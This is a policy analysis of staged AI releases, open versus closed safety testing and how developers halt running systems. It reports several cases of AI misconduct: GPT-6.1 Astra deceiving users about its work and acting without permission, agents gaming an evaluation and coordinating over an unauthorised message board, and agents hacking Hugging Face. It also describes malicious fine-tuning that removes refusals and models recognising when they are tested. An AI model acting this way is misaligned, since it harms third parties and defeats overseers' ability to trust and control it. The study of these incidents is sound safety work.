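By August the partners had some results, and OpenAI reported that 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. A person had selected some of the GPT-2 samples, as a propagandist would. Detection was harder than the company had hoped. It thought a working detector would need 99.9% to 99.99% accuracy, but existing methods reached the low to mid nineties. OpenAI planned to publish the largest model within a few months, but said that a partner's findings or malicious use of the August version could change this plan.

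That was a stopping rule of a sort, though it did not specify how much misuse, or which finding, would be enough. The results by November were mixed. Middlebury's researchers had trained versions of GPT-2 to write propaganda for white supremacy, Marxism, jihadist Islamism and anarchism. OpenAI's new detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, well short of the standard OpenAI had set in August. But OpenAI had found no strong evidence of misuse, although people had discussed using the model for spam and phishing. It also noted that the full model's text was only slightly more credible than the August model's, which made OpenAI more inclined to publish.

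This last reason shows a weakness of deciding one step at a time. The final step added 0.19 points, but the last two steps together added 0.84. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* warns that small increases in risk can compound across releases even when each looks acceptable. A developer that compares each stage only with the previous one may never see an increase large enough to make it stop.

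OpenAI was losing control over whether a model like GPT-2 would be released. By August it had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Most were cautious too. Hugging Face chose not to release the large version, and the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington adopted a staged release for Grover, a similar model. Connor Leahy, an independent researcher, announced that he would publish his replication in defiance of OpenAI, then changed his mind after talking to the company and other researchers.

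*OpenGPT-2*, by Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, describes how two master's students at Brown University with no previous experience in language modelling trained a model as large as the full GPT-2 by adapting the code for Grover. Google provided the computing free, which they valued at about $50,000. Their model predicted text about as well as OpenAI's on most of the datasets they tried. They released its weights by the end of August, more than two months before OpenAI released its own. They argued that withholding the original protected nobody, because many others could also replicate it, and that large language models were the best available tool for detecting machine-written text.

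Opinion on the staged release divided partly by profession. According to CSET's essay, many machine-learning researchers saw a bid for publicity that damaged academic openness, while people in AI policy mostly welcomed it, even if this model was not especially risky. MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) quoted Cohen's complaint that withholding the model slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed replication. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, thought staging was of little use for work so easy to copy, but might be valuable as a precedent. OpenAI's policy director, Jack Clark, defended it on similar grounds, arguing that the field would need examples of how to handle high-stakes research and that somebody had to create them.

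The precedent it set is a better defence of the staged release than the lack of visible misuse. We cannot infer from that lack that the delay prevented misuse, because we would also see none if the model were harmless, and OpenAI admitted that it could not be aware of every threat. By November other developers had released larger models, and OpenAI completed the last stage partly to give the field a full test case. The norm of holding back also had some effect on groups that replicated the model. Several withheld their versions voluntarily, but the norm failed when a single group disagreed and made the full model available.

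### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model than Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reported that the company feared the model would make large-scale cyberattacks more likely that year. Anthropic's announcement, *Project Glasswing*, named eleven outside partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, JPMorganChase, Microsoft, Nvidia and the Linux Foundation. Roughly 40 more organisations that build or maintain critical software got access.

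OpenAI had used its stages largely to find out how dangerous GPT-2 was. Anthropic already believed that Mythos Preview was dangerous, and wanted to give defenders a head start before attackers had anything comparable. According to CRN's *5 Things To Know On Anthropic’s Claude Mythos And ‘Project Glasswing’*, Anthropic expected the partners to search their own systems for vulnerabilities, examine finished programs from the outside and run mock attacks. It promised to share what it learned with the rest of the industry. Its stages were meant mainly to find weaknesses in the world's software and allow time to repair them before access widened.

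According to the 22 May update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company and its roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity in six weeks. Verifying, reporting and patching the flaws had become slower than finding them. Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 severe flaws to the maintainers of open-source software, and that 75 of these had been fixed. Some maintainers, already short of time and dealing with many poor AI-written bug reports, asked the company to slow down.

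A head start helps only if defenders use it to fix flaws, so the share of known flaws with a fix is the obvious measure of whether to move to the next stage. Of those 530 flaws, 14% had a fix. On 2 June, eleven days after the update, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that about 150 more organisations would join, provided they met its conditions. Anthropic had worked on the expansion with its partners, open-source maintainers and the US government. There is a good case for adding defenders at that point, because a company that finds flaws in its own code can fix them without waiting for a volunteer. But the new organisations would also find flaws in shared open-source code, adding to a backlog that was already too long. A week after the announcement, and nine weeks after Glasswing began, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public.

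Some people reached Mythos Preview without authorisation, even though access was limited to Glasswing members. On 6 October Anthropic said that existing members would move into an expanded Cyber Verification Program with three tiers. Security teams, including those outside Glasswing, can now apply for the tier that suits their work. Anthropic still decides who gets in, and teams that qualify get advanced cyber abilities with fewer blocks.

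### GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon

OpenAI widened access to GPT-6 Astra both by user and by function. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that only a small group of testers would get the model's full cyber abilities, while everyone else would get the model quickly. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) described a release that began on 3 September with a limited set of organisations, followed "over the coming days" by paying ChatGPT users and API customers. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests. OpenAI plans to expand access and relax those safeguards through a programme called Daybreak.

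OpenAI controlled entry to both groups and can learn different things from each. The testers can show what the model does for a skilled user when it does not refuse, while the public, intentionally or not, tests whether the refusals hold. A few days may be enough to find an obvious weakness in the refusals, since people start attacking a new model's safeguards immediately, and Amazon's researchers got around some of Fable's within three days. But a few days is too short to detect harms that build up slowly. Solaiman estimates that serious research on a model's social effects takes at least weeks, and sometimes years. If ordinary users got past the refusals, OpenAI would have a strong reason to delay the next step of Daybreak, because its separation of the two groups would have failed.

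Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September with restricted initial access, as Business Today reported in *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks* (2026). A company may restrict a launch for reasons other than safety, such as a chip shortage. Argon's launch is a staged release in the full sense only if what Google learns from the first users can delay or prevent wider access. A week after the announcement, it was too early to tell whether this was the case.

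### Whether the first users are a fair test

The first users a developer admits usually differ from later ones. Glasswing's partners are professional defenders with reputations to protect, so their good conduct is weak evidence of what a criminal would do with Mythos.

Developers can narrow this gap by recruiting people to act as the missing users, as Middlebury's researchers did when they stood in for extremists and trained GPT-2 on extremist ideologies. They can also give up some control over who gets early access. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a survey of large general-purpose models, recommends leaving that decision to a neutral third party, which would reveal more kinds of use. This might also reassure auditors who fear losing their access if they publish unflattering results. Even then, a staged release may not reveal every use, as the survey acknowledges.

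Some harms appear only when many people use a model at once. No single Glasswing partner would have noticed that maintainers could not keep up with the bug reports, because the strain came from all the partners' reports combined. This is a reason to widen access in moderate steps. The strain was visible at about 50 partners, before Anthropic roughly quadrupled the number. But moderate steps work less well for harms with a tipping point. If a market becomes unstable only when most of its traders rely on the same model, it may look healthy during the earlier stages. The developer then has to rely on its ability to go back a step.

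### Insiders and publicity

Choosing who gets early access also gives those companies an advantage. Several of Glasswing's partners are among the richest companies in the world, and they could secure their products with a tool that smaller competitors lacked. The security advantage is fairly easy to defend, because millions of other people use those products, Anthropic included the Linux Foundation and many maintainers of shared software, and a patch protects everyone who installs it. The commercial advantage is harder to defend, because a firm that has worked with a stronger model for six months keeps that experience after its competitors get access. Published entry conditions and a quick second stage would shorten the advantage, but the developer would still choose who gets access, which Solaiman believes contributes to the concentration of power.

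A developer can also benefit from the publicity of calling its model too dangerous to release. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier called the project "a fantastic PR move" and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. He objected that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic withheld the details needed to check its account. Developers have a reason to withhold details of unpatched flaws, which could help attackers, but that reason no longer applies once a flaw is fixed.

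The record of fixed flaws also has problems. After five months, VulnCheck, a security company, examined Anthropic's ledger of Glasswing's results. The main list contained 82 entries from the standard public catalogue of vulnerabilities, but a separate list of the same entries contained 70. For security advisories on GitHub, the figures were 77 and 49. VulnCheck could not reconcile any of these numbers with Anthropic's claim of 421 fixes. Developers often fix a flaw without giving it a catalogue number, so the fixes may well be real. VulnCheck suspected careless record-keeping, and still thought AI tools such as Claude were very valuable for finding vulnerabilities.

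Defenders of staged release can reply that a company loses customers by restricting a model, which makes it an expensive way to advertise. This is only partly convincing, since the attention may bring in more customers later. A more informative question is whether the results of a stage could have led the developer to stop. If a developer announces in advance which results would make it stop, and lets outsiders check those results, the stage can hurt its reputation as well as help it. OpenAI partly did this in 2019 by publishing its partners' findings, including unwelcome ones, but it never set a level of misuse or credibility at which it would stop.

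### Stages before open weights

A developer that intends to publish its weights can use the same stages as a closed developer, up to the last one. The Chinese company Z.AI did so with GLM-5.3, citing the risk that people would use the model for harm as well as good. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which Z.AI wrote with the safety organisation Concordia AI, describes how vetted security partners first evaluated the model in controlled settings. Z.AI then offered wider access and an API, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations and preparations. This account is partly Z.AI's description of its own conduct.

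A leak can end the hosted stage early. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before releasing the weights. According to Solaiman, the weights leaked 12 days after the service began, so the developer lost whatever it might have learned from a longer trial.

A hosted trial also tests the model with its safeguards in place, but people who download the weights can remove those safeguards. A year without incidents on Z.AI's servers would therefore be weak evidence of how a modified copy would behave on someone else's servers. The framework recommends that developers attack their own model before release, by training it for misuse and editing its weights, and that auditors get full access to it. These measures produce more relevant evidence, but every outside auditor with a copy of the weights is another possible source of a leak.

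Publishing smaller versions first, as OpenAI did with GPT-2, avoids part of this problem because the public can modify each version and researchers can see what happens. Each release is irreversible but adds only a limited amount of new ability. The method works if the larger model's abilities can be predicted from the smaller one's. If a dangerous ability appears only at the largest size, researchers cannot detect it in the earlier versions.

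Once the largest weights are public, the developer cannot return to an earlier stage. Waiting leaves the developer free to release them or not, but researchers and businesses that could have used the weights go without them in the meantime. Waiting is most useful while testers are still finding problems, and much less so once they have stopped. It can also give society time to prepare. Under the framework, risk depends partly on society's resilience, so weights too dangerous to publish this year may be acceptable next year if defenders have by then fixed the flaws the model can find. How long a developer can usefully wait depends on how soon somebody else releases an equivalent model.

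## Consistent safety testing: one known version compared with many modified ones

Each step of a staged release ends in a decision, which is only as good as the tests behind it. Advocates of closed development say it makes testing more consistent, because the developer tests one known model and then serves it to everyone. A published model soon exists in many altered forms. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), a commentary that defends open models, counts over 38,000 shared derivatives of the French company Mistral's models, 140,000 of Meta's Llama and 160,000 of Alibaba's Qwen, which is more than any developer could test.

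### What "consistent" can mean

"Consistent testing" can mean that the model a developer tests is the one people later use, that the developer runs the same tests on every new version, or that all developers have to meet the same standard.

Closed weights make it much easier to ensure that the model in use is the one that was tested, because the host decides which file its servers load. However, changing the system prompt or a classifier also changes what users get, even if the weights stay the same. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* recommends that developers test again after any material change to the training data, the later training, the model's tools or the form of release. A closed developer can do this for every copy of its model, while an open developer can do it only for the versions it publishes.

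Closed developers can also repeat tests easily, since they have all their old versions and can keep the test questions secret so that nobody trains a model on the answers. But open weights have the advantage that a downloaded file does not change, and a researcher can use a digital fingerprint to confirm that she has exactly the file a colleague tested years ago. If the colleague tested a hosted model, the provider may have since retired it.

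Closed weights do not by themselves create a common standard, because two closed companies can choose different tests and pass marks. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated their own safety frameworks in 2025, and note that most such measures are voluntary. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, developers often don't state what kind of attacker they have in mind. A model that adds little to a trained virologist's knowledge may help a novice considerably, so two companies that assume different attackers could reach opposite conclusions about equally capable models without either making a mistake.

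### How a test result becomes a decision

Most large developers link tests to decisions through capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability set in advance. This became common practice after the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. Under these policies, if a model reaches a threshold, the company must add specified safeguards or withhold the model. For example, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets a "High" threshold in biology, which a model reaches if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, beyond what they could get without it.

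No company can test that directly, so developers rely on substitutes. Automated tests put a fixed set of questions or tasks to the model. In expert red-teaming, specialists try to get dangerous help from it. In an uplift trial, some people attempt a task with the model and others without it, and researchers compare the results. The developer then judges whether the evidence shows that the model has reached the threshold, and if so, whether its safeguards reduce the risk enough for release. At a high enough level, the developer may withhold the model from general release, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview.

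Safety tests sometimes cannot settle whether a model is dangerous. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because testing could not rule out meaningful help to novices trying to make biological weapons. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* reports that in February 2026 Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 might help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction, and warned that it might soon be impossible to get a clear answer about the next threshold. David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, told the Canadian House of Commons that month that existing tests can show that a model is dangerous but not that it is safe. When a model fails a dangerous task, it may lack the ability, or the testers may have used the wrong prompt or given it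 too little time.

A closed developer that is still unsure whether a model is dangerous can release it with strict safeguards and adjust them later, but an open developer has to resolve that doubt before publication. For this reason, the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* sets a lower threshold for dangerous capabilities in open models, so a capability that a closed developer could safely offer may be too dangerous to publish. The framework acknowledges that this assumes the closed developer's safeguards and internal governance work.

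### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, which carries the Wall Street Journal's report, says the model was better than OpenAI's earlier ones at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without human help. In internal tests, however, it was more deceptive than its predecessor and did not always tell users the truth about what it had or had not done. It was also more likely to go ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools and services when this might be unsafe.

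Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off behind the second fault. A model that gives up whenever it meets an obstacle is lazy, but training it to persist can lead it to exceed its authority. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models, but Jain said it "didn't quite meet the bar".

OpenAI could recognise the decline because it had comparable results for the previous model. It had no such comparison for sycophancy when it released the faulty GPT-4o update. The Astra tests also differed from capability threshold tests, which measure what a model could do for someone with bad intentions. OpenAI rejected GPT-6.1 Astra because of what the model tended to do for ordinary users. A model can do well on either kind of test and badly on the other.

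Testing stopped this release, even though stopping it put OpenAI at a disadvantage. The announcement came a day before the company's annual developer conference, where it has often launched products, and on the day Anthropic released a competing model. But this is a single case, which Mint calls rare, and it followed a summer of security incidents that had put OpenAI under unusual scrutiny. Mint gives no scores or pass mark, so readers cannot tell how far short the model fell, or whether OpenAI would have stopped it without those incidents.

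The decision did not depend on closed weights either, since an open developer can also cancel a release before publishing the weights. Closed weights would have mattered more if the model had passed, because OpenAI could then have expected customers to get the behaviour it had tested. If the weights had been published, other developers could have trained the model to be more or less honest.

OpenAI also kept the shelved model. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* reports that the company will use it as a base for further training. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that Jain said the company sets a particularly high bar for models it releases to users. This suggests that a model can fail the release test and still be acceptable for internal use.

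### Testing what others could make of a model

When a developer tests an open-weight model as published, a low score on dangerous tasks may mean only that the model refuses to answer. In one extreme case, OpenAI tested gpt-oss-120b on a set of long questions about creating biological threats before releasing it in August 2025. The version meant for publication scored zero because it refused them all. After OpenAI trained the model to stop refusing and trained it further in biology, it scored higher than human experts.

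Nobody can test every derivative, so a developer can try to build the most dangerous version that a capable attacker could make itself. If that version is still below the threshold, versions made by less capable attackers should be too, and one test can replace thousands. This works only if the testers are at least as skilled as the attackers.

Safety tests of an open-weight model have to simulate a strong attacker, even if the developer worries mainly about amateurs. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* distinguishes ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams, and well-resourced groups with means comparable to the original developer's. Ordinary users rarely know how to retrain a large model, but once a professional team has removed the safeguards and posted the result, anyone can download it.

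### OpenAI's study of gpt-oss

Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, describe how OpenAI put this idea into practice. They imagined an attacker with technical expertise, strong training infrastructure and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but who could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. They then took the attacker's role themselves, using OpenAI's own reinforcement learning methods, in which a model learns from rewards for successful answers.

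The researchers first rewarded gpt-oss for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell almost to zero, and the model kept its general ability. For biology, they then trained it to use a web browser better and gave it questions from public and internal collections. They also had o3, a closed OpenAI model, insert errors into laboratory protocols so that gpt-oss could practise finding them. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, competition exercises in which players break into a prepared system to find hidden text. They blocked web pages that contained solutions.

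The main comparison was with o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below its High threshold in both fields. For biology, the researchers used a version of o3 that did not refuse requests, to approximate what an attacker might get by jailbreaking it. They also tested three Chinese open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

| Test | What it measures | Experts' score | The maliciously trained gpt-oss |
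|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge | Practical know-how that is hard to find in print | 80% | One point above o3; similar to Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | Finding errors in laboratory protocols | 54% | Below o3 and the experts; slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
| Gryphon Free Response | Long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat | About 20% | Above the experts, below o3; level with the other open models |
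| TroubleshootingBench | Explaining why experiments failed, using protocols that are not online | – | Below o3, above the other open models |

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* puts gpt-oss slightly behind the closed model on tacit knowledge rather than slightly ahead, but the two were about level either way. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, helped run four further tests. On average, the altered gpt-oss did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with a browser.

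The extra training barely improved the model's cybersecurity performance. Its gain on professional-level challenges was smaller than the margin of error, and it still scored below o3. In simulated computer networks, where an attack takes a long series of steps, every model scored zero unless the researchers gave it hints. Most of the failures came from managing time badly, misusing tools and abandoning promising approaches too early, and had little to do with knowledge of hacking.

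Wallace and colleagues also considered an attacker who keeps trying. They estimated that the model would need 367 attempts to reach a 75% success rate on the professional challenges. That many attempts might be practical for someone privately searching public code for weaknesses, but on a live system they would probably attract attention.

They concluded that releasing gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological capabilities available from open models but would not significantly advance the frontier. This conclusion contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

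### How much the study can support

Wallace and colleagues compared their own model, gpt-oss, with other open models but gave malicious training only to gpt-oss, so they probably underestimated how dangerous the others could become. This strengthens their conclusion that gpt-oss added little to the danger from open models.

The absolute level of danger is less certain. Their training data was small and included no real, previously unknown software flaws. They used simple tools, although earlier research had got better results from systems that divide a task among several agents. Most of their tests measured harmless skills that they took to be bottlenecks in an attack. A more inventive attacker might have got further.

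The result also covers only the methods available when the test was run. An attacker in 2027 can combine the gpt-oss weights released in 2025 with better tools, larger training datasets and the outputs of stronger models. OpenAI can repeat the test with the same improvements, but if the model then exceeds the threshold, the company cannot withdraw the copies. A test for an open release therefore has to anticipate later methods, whereas a closed developer can test again when new methods appear and change access accordingly.

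Wallace and colleagues warned that comparing each release only with existing models can hide a gradual rise in danger, a risk that also applied to GPT-2's staged release. They also expected that even small open models might reach the High threshold if progress continued, and that developers would then need new ways to release them safely.

### Pre-release assessment since gpt-oss

The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* now treats such tests as a necessary step before open release. It explains that testers who only question a model learn the minimum it can do, and that modifying the model brings them closer to finding the maximum. Attackers can fine-tune a model, merge it with another, or steer its internal activity while it runs. The framework adds that the gap between a model with safeguards and the same model without them grows with model size, so developers should estimate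 it before deciding how large a model to train.

Nobody yet knows how to rigorously estimate a model's worst-case behaviour under realistic tampering, which *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists as an unsolved problem. A developer could avoid part of the problem by making the model harder to alter, but the best methods for making a trained model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge withstand only a few hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning.

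Removing dangerous material before training looks more promising. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites an experiment in which filtering out text about biological hazards made a model more than ten times as resistant to relearning the material as safeguards added afterwards did. OpenAI had less encouraging results with gpt-oss. It filtered the training data and roughly halved several collections of biological text, but the model did as well in biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability that had not had that reduction. The two findings may be compatible, because a model can still learn a great deal from half of a large collection.

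Worst-case tests also miss harm that nobody intends. Ordinary fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's safeguards, so a clinic that adapts an open model to its own records might make it less safe without noticing. Finding such cases would require testing the modified models themselves. Casper and colleagues consider this an open problem because there are many varied models, new ones appear constantly, and tampering tests need a lot of computing power.

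Closed developers that offer fine-tuning have a smaller version of the same problem, because they no longer have one known version of a model. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out that researchers used fine-tuning to remove safeguards from the open Llama 2 and also from the closed GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI let customers fine-tune as a paid service. It concludes that restricting open weights leaves the underlying weakness in place. The weakness does remain, but the developer can inspect the customer's training data, test the customised model before serving it, and delete it, since every version stays on the developer's own servers.

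### Four objections to closed testing

The most obvious objection is that a closed developer judges the safety of its own models. OpenAI designed the gpt-oss study, carried out most of it and then used it in deciding to release its own product. The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra shows that internal testers can reach an unwelcome conclusion and have the company act on it. But outsiders learned of that conclusion because OpenAI chose to act on it and discuss it publicly. If a company overrules its testers, the public may never learn what they found.

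Outside testers could correct this, but they often have limited access and time. If they can only send requests to a closed model, their results set only a lower bound on what it can do, for the reason the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* gives. Time runs short even in a cooperative project. The tests with SecureBio left out Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, which were among the most relevant competitors, because both came out after the analysis was complete.

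A third difficulty is that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, as Bengio and colleagues report. Suppose that 10 of every 100 models are dangerous, and that a test catches 8 of those 10 and never raises a false alarm. Then 92 models pass, of which 2 are dangerous, or about 2%. Now suppose that half of the 8 recognise the test and behave well during it. Then 96 pass, of which 6 are dangerous, or about 6%. Repeating the test would help if it missed those models by chance, but a model that recognises the test once will probably recognise it again, so consistent testing would probably repeat the error.

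People with access to a model's weights can investigate it better, by examining its internal activity or fine-tuning it to bring out a hidden ability. A closed developer can do this with its own model, and anyone can do it with an open one, but outsiders with only hosted access to a closed model usually cannot.

The last objection is that a hosted model can change without notice. A professor who tests a service in March may be describing a product that no longer exists in May, as happened on a small scale when Anthropic added a classifier to Fable 5. This drawback comes with the ability to repair a model quickly. Providers can reduce it by offering fixed, dated versions, announcing changes, and repeating the relevant tests after each change. But customers have to trust the provider not to change the version behind a given name, whereas people with downloaded weights can check that theirs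 is the same.

### Outside evaluators and audits

Companies already invite some outside testing, such as SecureBio's work on gpt-oss and the American government's tests of Fable 5's safeguards. In both cases, the company and the outside body cooperated on a particular model. This is useful, but it does not give outsiders a lasting view of how the company tests its models and makes decisions.

In September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed a closer arrangement, with third-party evaluators embedded in AI companies. His essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, also called for the industry to slow down so that safety measures could keep pace, a call mentioned in CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. Amodei committed Anthropic to embedding evaluators without waiting for others, and the news agency ANI reported that OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to match the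 commitment. By 7 October the pledges were less than four weeks old, too recent to judge by results. The concerns that stopped GPT-6.1 Astra about two weeks after the essay came from OpenAI's own researchers.

Embedded evaluators could answer several of the objections. They could test versions that never reach the public, see which results the company discards, and examine the weights without taking a copy away. But if the company chooses the evaluators, limits what they see, and approves what they publish, their work may add little beyond reassurance. A company can also end a voluntary arrangement when it becomes inconvenient.

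Audit laws such as Illinois's SB 315 replace that discretion with a legal duty. Other laws have mostly aimed at transparency. California's SB 53, for example, requires frontier developers to publish how they govern and reduce risks. The European Union's code of practice goes further by calling on providers of models with systemic risk, including openly licensed ones, to evaluate them, run adversarial tests and report serious incidents. Florida's attorney general has asked a court to stop OpenAI from deploying new models without external verification of their safety, according to Asianet Newsable.

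*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* considers it unclear whether companies would keep their commitments under pressure, so it is useful that an audit can establish whether a company followed its own testing plan. But the plan itself may be weak, and unless a law or regulator also sets minimum tests and thresholds, each developer is still held only to its own standard.

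### The same standard for open and closed models

In July 2026, Amodei proposed mandatory safety testing for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, to address this gap. Some defenders of open weights would accept something similar. AI Frontiers opposes restrictions based on speculative risks, but suggests that governments could, if necessary, require frontier developers to obtain third-party evaluations before release, share the findings with bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute, and document their reasons for releasing the model.

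Regulators could apply the same standard to open and closed models but test them differently. The standard would be how much harm people could do with what the developer plans to release. Regulators would assess a closed model as a service with its safeguards, including whatever a determined user could get by jailbreaking it, and an open model as the weights and everything an attacker could make from them. An open model would then fail more often than an equally capable closed one. Its developer might feel unfairly treated, but the difference would come from what each company releases.

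Cost is a stronger objection. Few universities or small companies could afford to spend millions on a malicious training run or hire the biologists to design it. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* would therefore scale testing to the model's ability. It reserves the most intensive testing and outside audits for open models that are more capable than the best closed ones, and allows simplified evaluation for those well below that level.

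The two sides still disagree about what to do when tests are inconclusive. AI Frontiers argues that powerful open models should be legal by default and restricted only when there is confident evidence of unacceptable risk. Under that rule, developers could release a model that nobody can show to be either safe or dangerous. If regulators instead required proof of safety, no capable model could pass, on Krueger's view of testing. A workable law would need a standard between these two, such as an agreed level of remaining doubt, and could reasonably allow less doubt for a release that nobody can reverse.

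### Do open weights receive more independent testing?

Open weights make more kinds of independent testing possible, and researchers can publish what they like without fear of losing access. Even the gpt-oss study benefited from open weights, because OpenAI could test its competitors' open models directly and could have given them malicious training too. No competitor could have done the same to o3.

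The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which generally favours openness, says that the benefit of letting anyone examine a model depends on a community with the skills and coordination to act on what it finds. Popular models attract attention, but most of the 160,000 derivatives of Qwen have probably never had a serious safety test. A closed model may therefore be better understood than an open one if many specialists have attacked it under contract.

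Timing also limits how much independent testing of open models can help halt a dangerous one. Most of it begins once the weights are public, when testers who find conclusive evidence of danger can only warn users, help defenders prepare and influence the next release. To help stop a release, outside auditors would have to examine the weights before publication. A closed developer could offer auditors the same access on its own servers. They could then examine the weights about as thoroughly as someone with a downloaded copy, although there would be far fewer of them and the developer would choose them unless the law provided otherwise.

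## Stopping a system inside the developer's own organisation

A capable model can do harm while its developer is still testing it. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, during an internal evaluation of their hacking ability. (An agent is a model that uses software tools to work through a task in many steps.) OpenAI had not published the weights of either model involved, and both ran on servers it controlled. Even so, the company did not identify its own agents as the likely attackers until 20 July.

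### Danger before release

The attack supports the objection that closed development moves the danger into internal deployments that outsiders cannot see. A developer that postpones release in response to danger also extends the period in which only its own staff can notice a fault.

Internal models may also run with weaker safeguards. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the model mainly responsible was a research prototype that the company never intended to release, and the other was GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model. Both ran without the safeguards that protect customers, because the evaluation was meant to measure their full abilities. OpenAI later devised a test and found that ChatGPT's usual system prompt and software could reduce a model's tendency to compromise the surrounding infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. In this respect, a model could be far more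 dangerous inside the company than as a product.

A developer of open models faces the same danger before publication, but a closed developer can keep a prototype to itself indefinitely.

Internal use can also protect the public by serving as another test before release. When OpenAI tried out an unusually persistent model internally, the model often looked for ways to act outside its test environment when earlier models would have stopped and gone back to the user. The company's pre-deployment tests had missed such failures, and the company paused access.

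### Four steps in stopping a running system

To stop a dangerous system that is already running, a developer has to do four things:

1. Notice that something is wrong.
2. Attribute it to a particular model and a particular run.
3. Reach every running instance, including saved versions of the model and other models trained from it.
4. Confirm that nothing continues elsewhere, for example on somebody else's computers.

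The US government's order to suspend Fable 5 named the models, so Anthropic only had to cut off access. With an internal system, the developer usually has to find out for itself that something is wrong and which model is responsible.

### The warnings before the attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's report gives enough dates to measure how long each step took.

| Date in 2026 | Days from the start of the attack | Event |
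|---|---|---|
| Late May | about −46 | An internal team sees agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission |
| 27 June | −14 | A security alert leads staff to the evaluation responsible; they advise that it need not stop |
| 5 July | −6 | After an outage, staff find that agents have taken over an internal service, and shut it down |
| 7 July | −4 | The evaluations resume |
| 11 July | 0 | Agents begin breaking into Hugging Face |
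| 16 July | +5 | Hugging Face announces that someone has attacked it |
| 19 July | +8 | An alert at OpenAI reveals unusual activity in its own systems |
| 20 July | +9 | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack and begins shutting them down |

The agents were trying to pass the evaluation by finding the answers instead of doing the tasks. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that none of the company's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another were among those 198. The agents rarely gave up, even when a task looked impossible, and some adopted goals that other agents suggested to them.

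OpenAI invited two researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and one from the safety group Redwood Research to study this behaviour. They published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). According to Greenblatt, about 1,200 agents used the unauthorised message board.

People at OpenAI had therefore noticed parts of the problem more than six weeks before the attack. Different teams saw the messages in May and handled the outage in July, and the leaders who handled the outage did not know about the message board or understand its significance. The staff who responded on 27 June had attributed the activity to the right evaluation. They could have ended it by giving up one evaluation run, but they did not think it dangerous enough to do so. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks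 before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed several such signs or failed to act on them.

OpenAI made the connection partly by luck. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the attack had affected its data. The alert two days later concerned OpenAI's own systems, and at first nobody linked it to Hugging Face. While investigating, OpenAI found some Hugging Face credentials that its agents had collected, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them in response to the attack (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). It had also found the name of an OpenAI server in its own records. If Hugging Face had not investigated, OpenAI might have taken much longer to learn what its agents had done.

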